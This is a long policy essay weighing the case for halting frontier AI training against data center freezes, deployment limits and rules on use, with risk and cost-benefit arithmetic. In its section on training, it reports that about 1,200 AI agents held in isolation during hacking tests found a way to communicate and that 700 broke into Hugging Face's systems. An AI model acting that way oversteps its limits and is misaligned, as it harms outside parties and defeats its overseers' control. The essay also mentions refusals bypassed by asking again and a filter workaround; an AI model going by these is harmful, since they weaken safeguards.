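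State freezes could do much more. Barkin and her co-authors expect the United States to add about 62 gigawatts in 2028, close to 30 percent of it in Texas. Most of that capacity is not yet under construction. Before Texas resumed permitting, they considered a long freeze there the biggest risk to their forecast. They were less worried about candidates who only wanted stricter conditions, because a developer can pay for a grid upgrade or change a cooling system and then build.

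Supporters and opponents largely agree that local moratoria push projects elsewhere. S&P Global reports a warning that broad moratoria lead developers to choose places with more predictable rules. The AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums* makes the same observation but concludes that the freeze should be national. It adds that a data center can raise bills for everyone served by the same utility, including residents of towns that refused to host one.

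A national freeze would slow American AI, and opponents argue that this would help China. The Washington Examiner quotes Senator John Fetterman, a Democrat: "I refuse to help hand the lead in AI to China." This is a serious objection to the federal bill, though a poor one to a zoning rule in Lysander. The United States has about five times as much AI computing capacity as China, according to the Oxford Martin estimate. If American capacity stood still and China's doubled every year, China would catch up in a little over two years. A shortage of advanced chips might keep China's capacity from growing that fast, but the export rule would give other countries a reason to buy Chinese chips as soon as those chips were good enough.

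### If the companies paid for everything

Local Progress' *No Buildout for Billionaires* (2026), a guide for local officials, argues that data centers strain water and energy supplies, pollute the air, drain public budgets through tax breaks and rarely deliver the promised benefits. Some places do benefit, including Loudoun County, Virginia, where data centers provide nearly half of property tax revenue and help keep taxes on homes down. But Virginia's sales tax exemption for the industry cost about $930 million in the 2023 fiscal year, so some of the county's gain comes at the expense of other Virginians.

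An aluminum smelter can also use hundreds of megawatts, and a town could object to one for many of the same reasons. The town would ask its owner to pay for the power lines, clean up the emissions and keep the noise down, but nobody would conclude that the world should stop making aluminum. If an AI company supplies its own clean power, pays all the costs it creates and uses little water, most of the local case against its data center disappears, however dangerous its next model might be.

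Special electricity rates can achieve much of this. Since July 2025, the utility AEP Ohio has required new data centers over 25 megawatts to pay for at least 85 percent of the power they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. This protects other customers if a data center closes early or never grows to its planned size. It also discourages speculative requests for power, and AEP Ohio's list of requests fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13. New York's moratorium bill has a similar provision, which would require utilities to put large data centers in a separate class of customers, according to LegiScan's *Legislative Research*.

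Siting rules can reduce conflicts over noise and land by keeping data centers away from homes. Pennsylvania now combines several of these measures. According to McGuireWoods, developers there must pay for their own energy infrastructure, meet binding environmental standards and get the local government's consent before the state will issue a permit. A town can therefore refuse a project, which is the main power a moratorium would give it, without stopping projects that other towns want.

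A short freeze can still make sense while a town or state has no such rules. A small planning office may never have handled a 300-megawatt application, and a developer has more reason to negotiate before it has a permit than after. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* argues that slower construction won't reduce the demand for computing power, and favors safeguards instead. But a freeze that lasts only until the safeguards are ready is compatible with that view.

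Payment can't resolve every objection to data centers. Some residents don't want a vast industrial building next to their farm, and they are entitled to vote against it even if it would lower their bills. Clean power may also be too scarce to meet demand for some years, so a company that buys a solar farm's output may leave someone else burning gas. This scarcity is a reason to limit how fast data centers grow in a region, but it applies equally to data centers that stream films.

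## Whether several moderate risks add up to a case for a halt

On their own, misuse, concentrated power and lost wages mostly justify something milder than a halt on training. But a halt would reduce several of these harms at once, while each milder remedy deals with only one. Advocates can therefore concede that no single harm justifies stopping frontier AI and still argue that governments should add up the benefits of a halt. Michael Dickens's case for a pause takes this form, because it relies on many problems remaining after developers solve alignment.

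### One halt, several harms

Suppose AI might cause five kinds of disaster over the next twenty years. A halt on training would halve the risk of an engineered pandemic and of a great-power war, and cut the other three risks by a quarter. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones.

| Harm | Chance without a halt | Chance with a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | 2% | 1% |
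| Great-power war | 3% | 1.5% |
| Permanent dictatorship | 4% | 3% |
| Gradual loss of human influence | 2% | 1.5% |
| Mass unemployment | 3% | 2.25% |
| At least one of the five | 13.3% | 8.9% |

If the five are independent, the chance of escaping them all without a halt is

0.98 × 0.97 × 0.96 × 0.98 × 0.97 ≈ 0.867,

which leaves a 13.3 percent chance of at least one disaster. The same calculation with a halt gives 8.9 percent. No single risk falls by more than 1.5 percentage points, but the total falls by more than four.

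### Where the sum goes wrong

The harms probably aren't independent, since a company's decisive lead and much of the danger of war both depend on fast progress. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of very fast progress, and the five disasters can happen only in that case. Each disaster's chance under fast progress must then be five times its overall chance in the table. The chance of at least one disaster is 10.6 percent without a halt and 7.7 percent with one, so the halt lowers the risk by less than three percentage points. Anyone who doubts that AI will improve fast therefore has to lower their estimates of several of these risks together.

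Double counting also inflates the total. A dictator who replaces his officials with AI might count in the table as both a permanent dictatorship and a loss of human influence. If every case of lost influence were also a case of dictatorship, the correct totals would be 11.5 percent and 7.5 percent.

A halt can also create dangers. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a working paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), lists many. AI work might move into the military or to less careful countries. If a halt came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse a later one that was needed. Bostrom also mentions a possible burst of progress after a halt and the abuse of enforcement powers. If a halt carried a 2 percent risk of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be 10.7 percent instead of 8.9, and the halt would lose about two-fifths of its benefit.

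Milder measures reduce the benefit of adding a halt. Suppose DNA screening and faster vaccines remove three-quarters of the pandemic risk, taxes and shared ownership remove three-quarters of the unemployment risk, and limits on AI soldiers and police halve the risk of dictatorship. The chance of at least one disaster then falls to 8 percent, which is lower than with a halt alone. Adding a halt would lower it to 5.2 percent, a further drop of less than three percentage points.

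Advocates can reply that using several remedies means paying for each one. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, found that a society facing many possible catastrophes shouldn't necessarily avert them all, even if averting each would be worth its cost on its own. Mapping Ignorance's *Which catastrophes should be averted?* illustrates this with a person who would give up 40 percent of their income to avoid either of two accidents, each of which costs 35 percent to avoid. After paying to avoid one, the person has less money and would give only 33 percent to avoid the other, so they leave that risk alone. This favors one policy that covers several harms, but only if the separate remedies are expensive. DNA screening costs a tiny share of anyone's income, so paying for it leaves almost as much for everything else.

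A halt with five justifications is also hard to end. Finke points out that governments might agree on a halt but disagree widely about how much weight to give unemployment relative to rogue AI. He recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes to society. If governments insisted on solving all five problems in the table, and each had an independent 80 percent chance of being solved within ten years, the chance of solving them all would be only 33 percent. It would make more sense to lift the halt once the total expected harm was low enough, though governments would then have to agree on the numbers.

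### Harms that make each other worse

Two disasters together may be much more than twice as bad as one. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive from accumulative existential risk. A decisive risk is the possibility of an abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, that causes human extinction or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. An accumulative risk comes from many smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

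Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulative risk with a scenario set in 2040. AI-made propaganda has nearly ended rational public debate, surveillance has eroded trust, and automation has eliminated almost 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out large areas on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust anyone resist efforts to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. A society that still trusted its institutions might have repaired the grid and recovered.

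This possibility strengthens the case for a halt. In the invented example, the chance of two or more of the five disasters is 0.7 percent if they are independent, and a halt reduces it to 0.3 percent. The halt lowers the chance of at least one disaster by a third but the chance of two or more by more than half, because the latter requires several things to go wrong together.

Correlation now also strengthens the argument. If all five disasters depend on very fast progress, as in the earlier calculation, the chance of two or more happening rises to 2.9 percent, and a halt cuts it to 1.4 percent.

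The weak point is the claim that society couldn't recover. Civilizations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. But most of those economies were growing again within a year or two, and connected countries can send each other vaccines and spare parts. The example shows that damage can spread quickly, but it doesn't show that society couldn't recover.

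Kasirzadeh also accepts that researchers still lack good methods for calculating how small risks combine. In response to accumulative risk, she proposes central oversight of advanced AI and a network of regulators to watch for damage building up across different parts of society, much as financial regulators watch for threats to the whole banking system. She doesn't propose a halt. If fragility is the problem, governments could also invest in backup power and emergency supplies, which would help in disasters unrelated to AI.

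### What a halt gives up

Economists have tried to work out how much danger the benefits of AI could justify. In Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones imagines AI that raises economic growth from 2 percent a year to 10 but might kill everyone. In the simplest version of his model, people should keep using it as long as

*g* ÷ *δ* > *v*.

Here *g* is the growth rate with AI, *δ* is the annual chance of extinction, and *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of an average person's consumption. For Americans today, *v* is about 6, so with 10 percent growth the break-even risk is about 1.7 percent a year. Jones shows that the verdict is sensitive to this risk, since people should go ahead at 1 percent but stop immediately at 2 percent.

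A fuller version considers a single risk at the moment people adopt AI. They should accept it if it is below

*δ** = 1 − *U*(without AI) ÷ *U*(with AI),

where *U* is the total wellbeing society can expect, assuming that it survives. The answer depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. If doubling anyone's income always adds about the same amount of wellbeing, society should accept a risk of up to 35 percent. If extra money matters less to people who are already rich, the limit falls to 4.9 percent, or to 1.9 percent on a still more cautious assumption. But if AI also halves the death rate, those two limits jump to 29 and 26.5 percent. Rich people have little use for more money, but they value extra years in which to enjoy what they have.

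These limits are for extinction, and they are much higher for lesser disasters. Jones treats the death of 10 percent of the population as equal to a 10 percent chance that everyone dies, so for a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity, the 4.9 percent limit would become 49 percent. If the disaster killed one person in a hundred, giving up the AI forever wouldn't be justified even if the disaster were certain. Jones notes that many people consider extinction worse than this comparison implies, which would justify more caution, but someone who has set extinction aside can't appeal to that intuition.

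Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, because everyone now alive will die of something. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average and that superintelligence could extend this to 1,400. Under these assumptions, launching it immediately would increase life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below 97 percent (1 − 40/1,400). If it added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

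Most advocates of a halt want to wait rather than give up superintelligence forever, and the limits for waiting are much lower. Bostrom's formula for the best launch date implies that waiting is worthwhile only if

*p* > (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*).

Here *p* is the risk of launching today, *m*₀ is the current annual death rate, *m*₁ is the death rate after a successful launch, and *r* is the rate at which the risk falls during the wait. He assumes *m*₀ is 2.5 percent and *m*₁ is about 0.07 percent. If safety work removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, people should wait only if the initial risk is above 18.6 percent. If it removes half each year, the threshold falls to 3.4 percent. Even when waiting is justified, the best delay is usually less than ten years.

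Bostrom allows *p* to stand for the share of the population that a launch would be expected to kill, so a 14 percent chance of a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would count as 1.4 percent. On these assumptions, that is too low to justify any delay. If superintelligence would add only 20 years of life, the two thresholds fall to 6.4 and 1.2 percent. A risk of 1.4 percent would then justify a delay if safety work halved the risk each year, but the best delay would be only about three months.

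The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position Häggström finds abhorrent under present circumstances. In the paper, Bostrom considers only people who are already alive, though he said in the LessWrong discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he would not endorse this view all things considered. His thresholds therefore give no weight to future people, which matters a lot for lasting harms. A dictatorship that survived for centuries, for example, would oppress billions of people who haven't been born yet.

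### How bad the harms must be

To compare a halt's benefits with its costs, both have to be in the same unit. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million. From this, Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimates that an average American's remaining life is worth about 180 years of consumption. A halt is then worthwhile if

reduction in expected loss × 180 > years of consumption that the halt costs.

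The expected loss from each harm is its probability multiplied by its severity, where a severity of 100 percent means that everyone dies. Suppose the severity is 2 percent for the pandemic, 10 percent for the war, 20 percent each for dictatorship and lost influence, and 1 percent for mass unemployment. These numbers are also inventions, and people will disagree most about the 20 percent, which treats life under a permanent dictatorship as a fifth worse than a free one. The halt in the first table then reduces the expected loss by

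(1% × 0.02) + (1.5% × 0.1) + (1% × 0.2) + (0.5% × 0.2) + (0.75% × 0.01) ≈ 0.48%.

That is as good as removing a 1-in-200 chance of extinction and is worth about ten months of everyone's consumption. Unlike the chance of at least one disaster, this sum is the same whether or not the harms are correlated, as long as they don't make each other worse. Almost two-thirds of it comes from dictatorship and lost influence. The pandemic and unemployment together contribute only 6 percent, so adding more harms of that size would barely change the result.

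The cost of a halt depends on what it delays. Goldman Sachs modestly predicts that AI will raise GDP by 7 percent, and losing that gain for five years would cost 0.35 years of consumption. Delayed medical progress could cost far more. If about 1 percent of people die each year, as Jones assumes, and the halted AI would have prevented a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would cost another 0.18 years of consumption.

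| What a five-year halt delays | Expected loss it must prevent | Average severity the harms must have |
|---|---|---|
| A 7% rise in consumption | 0.2% | 4% |
| A 7% rise in consumption and a tenth fewer deaths | 0.7% | 15% |
| Growth of 10% a year instead of 2% | 0.9% | 19% |
| A 7% rise in consumption and half as many deaths | 2.7% | 57% |

The growth row applies the assumptions behind Jones's 4.9 percent limit to a five-year delay. The last column assumes the halt lowers the five risks by 4.75 percentage points in total, as in the example. The average severity in that example is 10 percent, so the halt is worthwhile if it delays only a modest rise in consumption, but not in the other three cases.

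The rows on deaths probably overstate the harm from a halt, because most people who die are old and have fewer years left than the average American. Existing AI would also keep producing some medical advances during a halt. The calculations also leave out the value of keeping the option to stop.

Other adjustments weaken the case for the halt. Compared with the milder measures described earlier, it prevents an expected loss of only 0.36 percent. If enforcing it also carries a 2 percent risk of a war that kills a tenth of humanity, the net benefit falls to 0.16 percent, and the halt fails even the easiest test in the table. Jones's own use of the 180-year figure also favors those milder measures. Assuming that AI development continues, he finds that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on reducing the danger would be justified in most of the scenarios he considers.

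This result could reverse if some of the harms were permanent. If dictatorship and lost influence each had a severity of 50 percent instead of 20, perhaps because they would also harm future generations, the halt would prevent an expected loss of 0.93 percent compared with doing nothing. It would pass every test except the one in which AI halves the death rate. Subtracting what milder measures achieve and the risk of war would leave a benefit of 0.46 percent, enough to justify giving up a modest rise in consumption for five years. An advocate of a halt would therefore strengthen the case more by showing that one of these harms is likely to be permanent than by adding a sixth or seventh harm.

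## Whether to halt training or restrict deployment

Dictatorship, engineered pandemics and mass unemployment would all come from people running AI models, and a model that nobody runs does nothing. Governments could therefore let companies train whatever they like and instead restrict deployment, which means making a trained model available to outsiders or to the company's own staff. Whether this would be enough depends on the stage at which each harm can begin.

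### From training to publication

During training, a company adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. This used to harm nobody, except perhaps people living near the data center. But newer models also learn by carrying out tasks with real software, and they can do damage during training or testing. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when about 1,200 agents that it meant to keep isolated found a way to communicate. The law professor Perez (2026) recounts in *The Law of Stop* that 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A rival government may also feel threatened at this stage, before the model has done anything.

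Next, the company's own staff start using the model. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it. Insiders planning a coup would have their greatest advantage at this stage, because nobody else has a model as good.

Companies increasingly go on to a limited release, giving the model to a few outsiders such as security firms. This gives defenders a head start, but more people could then leak or abuse their access. Misuse by amateurs, most job losses, and most of the gradual handover of decisions to AI begin with public release, when anyone can pay to use the model.

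Finally, the weights may become public, either through theft or because the developer releases them as an open-weight model. Anyone can then run and modify the system. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the developer permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. When the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by asking again.

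Governments benefit from this freedom too. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) notes that the US government can run OpenAI's open-weight models on classified networks without negotiating a usage policy. A company that objects to mass surveillance can refuse to sell its services to a police state, but it can't stop the police from using a model they have downloaded.

### The case for restricting use

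The same model can help a doctor read a scan and help the police identify protesters. A rule on use can forbid the police use and still allow the medical one, as some cities have tried to do with facial recognition. A halt on training would deny better models to both the police and doctors.

Rules on use can also hold the right person responsible. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* favors regulating high-risk applications partly because this makes those most responsible directly liable. Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, argues in *Regulate AI use not AI development* that rules about how engineers build a model won't change whether a criminal is liable for using it to commit fraud. The firm has an obvious interest, but it is right about fraud. A court can fine a fraudster and compensate the victims, but it can't compensate the victims of a pandemic, and the threat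 of a lawsuit won't deter someone who wants to kill millions.

Another advantage of restricting use is that a country can do it alone. A rule that trucks must have human drivers, for example, works whatever China does. By contrast, Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States stopped training, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in only about six months.

Restricting deployment also lets researchers test the system they are worried about instead of guessing what it will be like. Under many of his assumptions, Bostrom favors developing very capable AI quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This approach relies on nobody stealing or misusing the model during the pause.

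Rules on customer use would not cover what a company does with its own model. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, proposes regulating large AI developers as companies instead of regulating particular models or uses, much as American law regulates banks and insurers. Such rules could cover internal use as well as sales.

### How well restrictions have held

In July 2025, OpenAI postponed its first open-weight model since GPT-2 to run more safety tests. It published the weights in August and could not recall them after that.

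Anthropic went further in April 2026, when it gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners. The model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system, according to *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026). But an unauthorized group reportedly got access on the day Anthropic announced the program, according to *Anthropic's Most Dangerous AI Reportedly Accessed by Unauthorized Group Days After Launch* (Hawley).

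In June, the US government imposed a halt on deployment. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, with filters on dangerous requests. Three days later, the Commerce Department cited a way around the filters and barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or its less restricted version, Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone. According to Perez, the company objected that other public models had comparable abilities. It then trained a new filter that blocked the workaround, and Fable returned worldwide on July 1.

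OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 Sol to government-approved customers that same month. It complied but said this kind of process shouldn't become "the long-term default", according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026). OpenAI released the model to the public about two weeks later.

In August, OpenAI slowed both training and release. It couldn't rule out that its unreleased model Astra had "critical" hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in its latest models' reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn by trial and reward. The company also put its largest planned training run on hold. These steps were voluntary, so they don't count as a halt, but they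 show that a company can stop training partway and resume. OpenAI released Astra first to selected cybersecurity and enterprise customers in September, according to AFP's *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

Google initially limited Gemini 4 Carbon to cybersecurity experts, as Park (2026) complained in *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon Tops Benchmarks, But You Can't Use It*. Thirteen days later, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced its general release in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*.

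How much time a delay gives defenders depends on competitors. If a company holds back a model for *d* months, and somebody else publishes an equally capable one without safeguards after *L* months, then

time gained = the smaller of *d* and *L*.

In July, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The Economist's *America should not imprison frontier AI* suggested that Chinese labs might take longer to catch up with Mythos, partly because they had fewer chips, but they didn't take much longer. The Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August and at first offered it only to trusted partners, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). By the end of September, Anthropic had found that this open-weight model had weak safeguards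 and hacking abilities in Mythos's class (Ahmed, 2026, *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*).

A second Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched Mythos 5 on three simulated networks, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Mythos 5 came out in June and Kimi's weights in November. So holding back a model probably keeps its hacking abilities from attackers for only about half a year. That delay is valuable for repairing software but much less useful for building vaccine factories. The lag may also be different in biology, which AISI didn't measure here.

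### The case for stopping training

A government has the best chance of keeping a model out of circulation before the model exists. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), who helped write the MIRI draft treaty, explains that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The weights of the top open models total around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Ordinary training also leaves copies on many machines, so a developer that deleted every copy of a dangerous model couldn't prove that it had.

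Barnett argues that once such a model existed, authorities would have to monitor what people run as well as what they train. That would be far more intrusive than the draft treaty. The treaty leaves clusters of up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored, but a cluster that size has 1.28 terabytes of memory, enough to hold the weights of one of those top open models. Inspectors would therefore have to find and watch much smaller clusters. Monitoring use also takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI, which has full access to its own machines, estimates that checking its models during training and testing takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity being checked.

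However, leaked weights don't give everyone the full benefit of a model. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out that running a model at scale still takes specialized chips that most people can't afford. A model running on sixteen chips could advise someone planning an attack, but it won't replace a bank's workforce. Leaks therefore give people worried about misuse a stronger reason to want training stopped than they give people worried about jobs.

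A competitor can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights, by training its own model on that model's outputs. This method, called distillation, requires only ordinary access, but it has limits. British and American government testers found that Kimi K3, an earlier Chinese model, was far behind the leading American models at hacking, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the gap. Limiting a model's release makes distillation harder, and halting training leaves competitors with no better model to copy.

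Restricting public deployment doesn't help if the danger is the company itself. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from the AI Futures Project, argues that delaying public release can make things worse, because the company keeps using the model while outsiders know less about what AI can do and have weaker tools for responding. The essay recommends delaying release only if the company also slows development and internal use. It even suggests that companies should release models able to automate AI research before using them for their own research.

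Early release would be reckless for a model that could also help a novice make a pandemic virus. The essay accepts that delaying the release of such a model probably reduces misuse in the short term, with less certainty about the longer term. Restricting release protects the public from terrorists but gives insiders a bigger advantage, and early release does the opposite. Halting training avoids this trade-off because neither group gets the model. This seems to me the best argument for halting training that doesn't depend on misalignment, though it applies only to models dangerous enough to make the trade-off serious.

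### Which harms call for which measure

A halt on training is most useful against harms that can begin before outsiders have the model.

| Reason for acting | Halt on training | Limits on release | Rules on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual loss of influence | Helpful: fewer decisions become possible to automate, but current models keep spreading | Helpful: adoption slows while the limits last | Helpful: people keep particular decisions, if competitors follow the same rules |
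| Biological weapons | Helpful, and necessary if a model could replace rare experts and its weights might leak | Helpful: filters stay in place until the weights leak | Little help: attackers ignore the law |
| Coup by company insiders | Helpful, and necessary if one company is far ahead and nobody can check it | Harmful: insiders gain a bigger advantage | Helpful: the law can keep AI soldiers out of one person's hands |
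| Repression by a government | Mostly beside the point: existing models can already sort messages and flag critics | Little help: the state can use published weights or its own model | Helpful only where courts can restrain the government |
| Job losses | Beside the point for work that current models can do, helpful for the rest | Helpful for a while: employers wait longer for better models | Helpful: chosen jobs get protection at once |
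| Lack of public consent to superintelligence | Necessary: building it may be impossible to undo | Too late: the company has already built it | Too late, for the same reason |
| War between great powers | Necessary if leaders fear a rival's decisive lead and nothing else reassures them | Beside the point: an army can use a model that nobody releases | Helpful against narrower dangers, such as AI launching nuclear weapons |
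| Electricity, water and noise | Beside the point: running existing models also takes data centers | Beside the point: internal use needs power too | Beside the point: harmless uses need power too |

A freeze on data center construction is a poor substitute for a training halt. ControlAI, a group that wants to prohibit superintelligence, predicts in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* that companies would put the money into better algorithms instead. It cites an estimate by former OpenAI researcher Andrej Karpathy that GPT-2, an early language model, may have cost about $43,000 to train, while an equivalent model now costs about $73.

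### What keeps spreading after training stops

Job losses and repression could continue under a halt on training, because people could put existing models to wider use. Barnett counts continued access to those models as an advantage, since people would give up less under a halt and accept it more easily. But with that access, a police force could extend its surveillance from one city to the whole country by buying more computers. Capabilities wouldn't stop improving completely either, since some models give better answers when they run for longer.

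AI also spreads as its price falls. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, AISI calculated that Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28. An employer who wouldn't replace a worker with AI at $12.50 per task might do so at $0.28.

A strict cap on training computation would slow the development of cheaper models, because they have to be trained too. DeepSeek's earlier R1 model took about four times as much computation as the MIRI draft would allow. A looser cap that applied only to systems more capable than today's would still let companies make cheaper versions of their existing models.

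People worried about jobs or surveillance therefore need rules on use whether or not training stops, and an authority able to enforce them. Perez examined 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found that nobody stopped the system in roughly 80 percent of them. For the economic and societal harms that somebody could have stopped, what was missing was mostly legal or institutional, not technical. Of the 40 laws and other governance instruments he surveyed, only seven had binding requirements for stopping AI, and none fully specified when a system could restart. The United States has no general law for stopping an AI system, so in June the Commerce Department used an export control. The order targeted foreigners, and Americans lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell the two groups apart.

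## Whether slow harms leave time to act later

The Commerce Department forced Fable 5 offline three days after its release. A government that can improvise that quickly may not need to halt frontier AI in advance. Lost wages, lost influence and entrenched power would mostly build up over years, so people could watch for each harm, check whether it was real and correct it. This objection applies to nearly every argument for a halt that doesn't depend on sudden takeover, and it is awkward for proponents because they often say themselves that the harm will be slow.

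### The case for watching and correcting

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this case most fully in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean that AI, like electricity and the internet, will change society over decades. They clarified later that year, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, that the word doesn't mean mundane or predictable. They expect the change to be slow because, after a model improves, companies still have to build products, people have to adopt them, and organizations have to rearrange their work. Electricity added little to measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI,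 but they used it for at most 3.5 percent of working hours.

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's benefits and harms come mainly from deployment, so fast progress in the laboratory needn't mean fast harm. They worry about inequality, surveillance and concentrated power, which they consider more important than catastrophic misalignment if AI is a normal technology. But they expect society to adapt. For example, after automated trading apparently contributed to the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, regulators added circuit breakers that pause trading.

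They want governments to invest in resilience, the ability to absorb a shock and keep working. That includes early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and a healthy free press, all of which would be useful even if their view of AI is wrong. They oppose "nonproliferation", their term for limiting who can get powerful AI, because it leaves AI in fewer hands and gives society a single line of defense. A worldwide halt on training would partly avoid concentrating AI in fewer hands, since nobody would get the better model, but it would still be a single line of defense. If someone found a much cheaper way to train models, a society that had relied on the halt would have little else to protect it.

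Narayanan and Kapoor have since qualified parts of the argument. In May 2026, the journalist Derek Thompson challenged them in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. He accepted that AI would affect jobs slowly but thought that cyberattacks and biological weapons called for extraordinary government action. In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they agreed that attackers don't have to wait for organizations to adopt AI. They still preferred resilience, because restrictions would delay the spread of dangerous abilities by only a few months. But they conceded that the US government has done little to build resilience, and warned that it might be forced into harsher, less effective measures.

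That is a serious concession, because resilience needs Congress to fund it, agencies to cooperate, and thousands of hospitals and utilities to then use the help. A government too slow to do this is also likely to be slow to correct harms as they appear.

In July, Narayanan told a machine learning conference that the framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as AI that improves itself (*What will be left for us to work on?*, 2026). In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research group that will study that possibility, among others (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026). The AI Futures Project rejects much more of the framework, disputing both that advanced AI will spread slowly and that progress has strict speed limits (*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*).

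### When waiting works

Waiting is safe only if

time to notice the harm + time to legislate < time until the harm is irreversible.

Both sides of this debate start from the moment the harm begins. Governments acted in time to protect the ozone layer after it had been damaged. British scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985, governments agreed two years later to cut the chemicals responsible, and the layer is slowly recovering. Lawmakers have been slower with AI. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT came out, and the Act's first prohibitions took effect in February 2025, after ChatGPT's release.

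Suppose a country hands the work of its tax and welfare offices to AI. After six years, so few people remember how to do the work that the government can't take it back. It takes four years to notice that the system treats people badly and three more to pass and enforce a law, so the law takes effect a year too late. The table shows what could change this timing, assuming that a slowdown delays the harm, the evidence of it and the point of no return equally.

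| | Years to notice | Years to legislate | Years until irreversible | Years to spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait and see | 4 | 3 | 6 | −1 |
| Slow AI to half speed | 8 | 3 | 12 | 1 |
| Pass a law in advance, with a trigger | 4 | 0.5 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Wait and see, AI twice as fast | 2 | 3 | 3 | −2 |
| Law in advance, AI twice as fast | 2 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.5 |

Slowing AI helps because the legislature keeps its usual pace. But if AI would otherwise move twice as fast, halving its speed only returns it to the original speed in the first row. Preparation still works in that case, with just six months to spare. Better measurement can also be enough. If a yearly audit exposed the bad treatment after two years instead of four, the government could wait and still act in time, at least at the original speed.

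Slow adoption therefore doesn't guarantee enough time to act. It gives people more time, but it can also make the harm take longer to notice, just as electricity's benefits took decades to show up in the statistics. Governments also have to decide to stop AI while they are still able to do so.

### How governments could lose the ability to halt

Barnett examines that second deadline in *The Closing Window*. He lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and considers five almost impossible to reverse. The most important are below.

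| What a halt needs | What could take it away | Could governments get it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of where the chips are | Smuggling, secret stockpiles and sales to many small buyers | With difficulty |
| A few chip factories to watch | The spread of chipmaking equipment | With difficulty |
| Training that requires huge data centers | Better algorithms | Almost impossible |
| | Training split across many small sites | With difficulty |
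| No model that is already too dangerous | One developer trains or releases such a model | Almost impossible |
| Public support | Dependence on AI at work and at home | With difficulty |
| Politicians willing to resist the companies | Lobbying and propaganda | Yes |
| Rivals that accept inspections | Distrust | Yes |

Better algorithms are the only item with a measured speed. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. The MIRI draft treaty would leave at most 16 chips unmonitored. If a training run needs 100,000 chips today, 16 chips could do the same job in the same time after about eight years at the low estimate, or about two at the high estimate. These dates may be too early, because many improvements may help only very large training runs. A commenter under *AI 2040* estimates that roughly 90 percent of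 improvements are of this kind, and such progress would slow once the large runs stopped.

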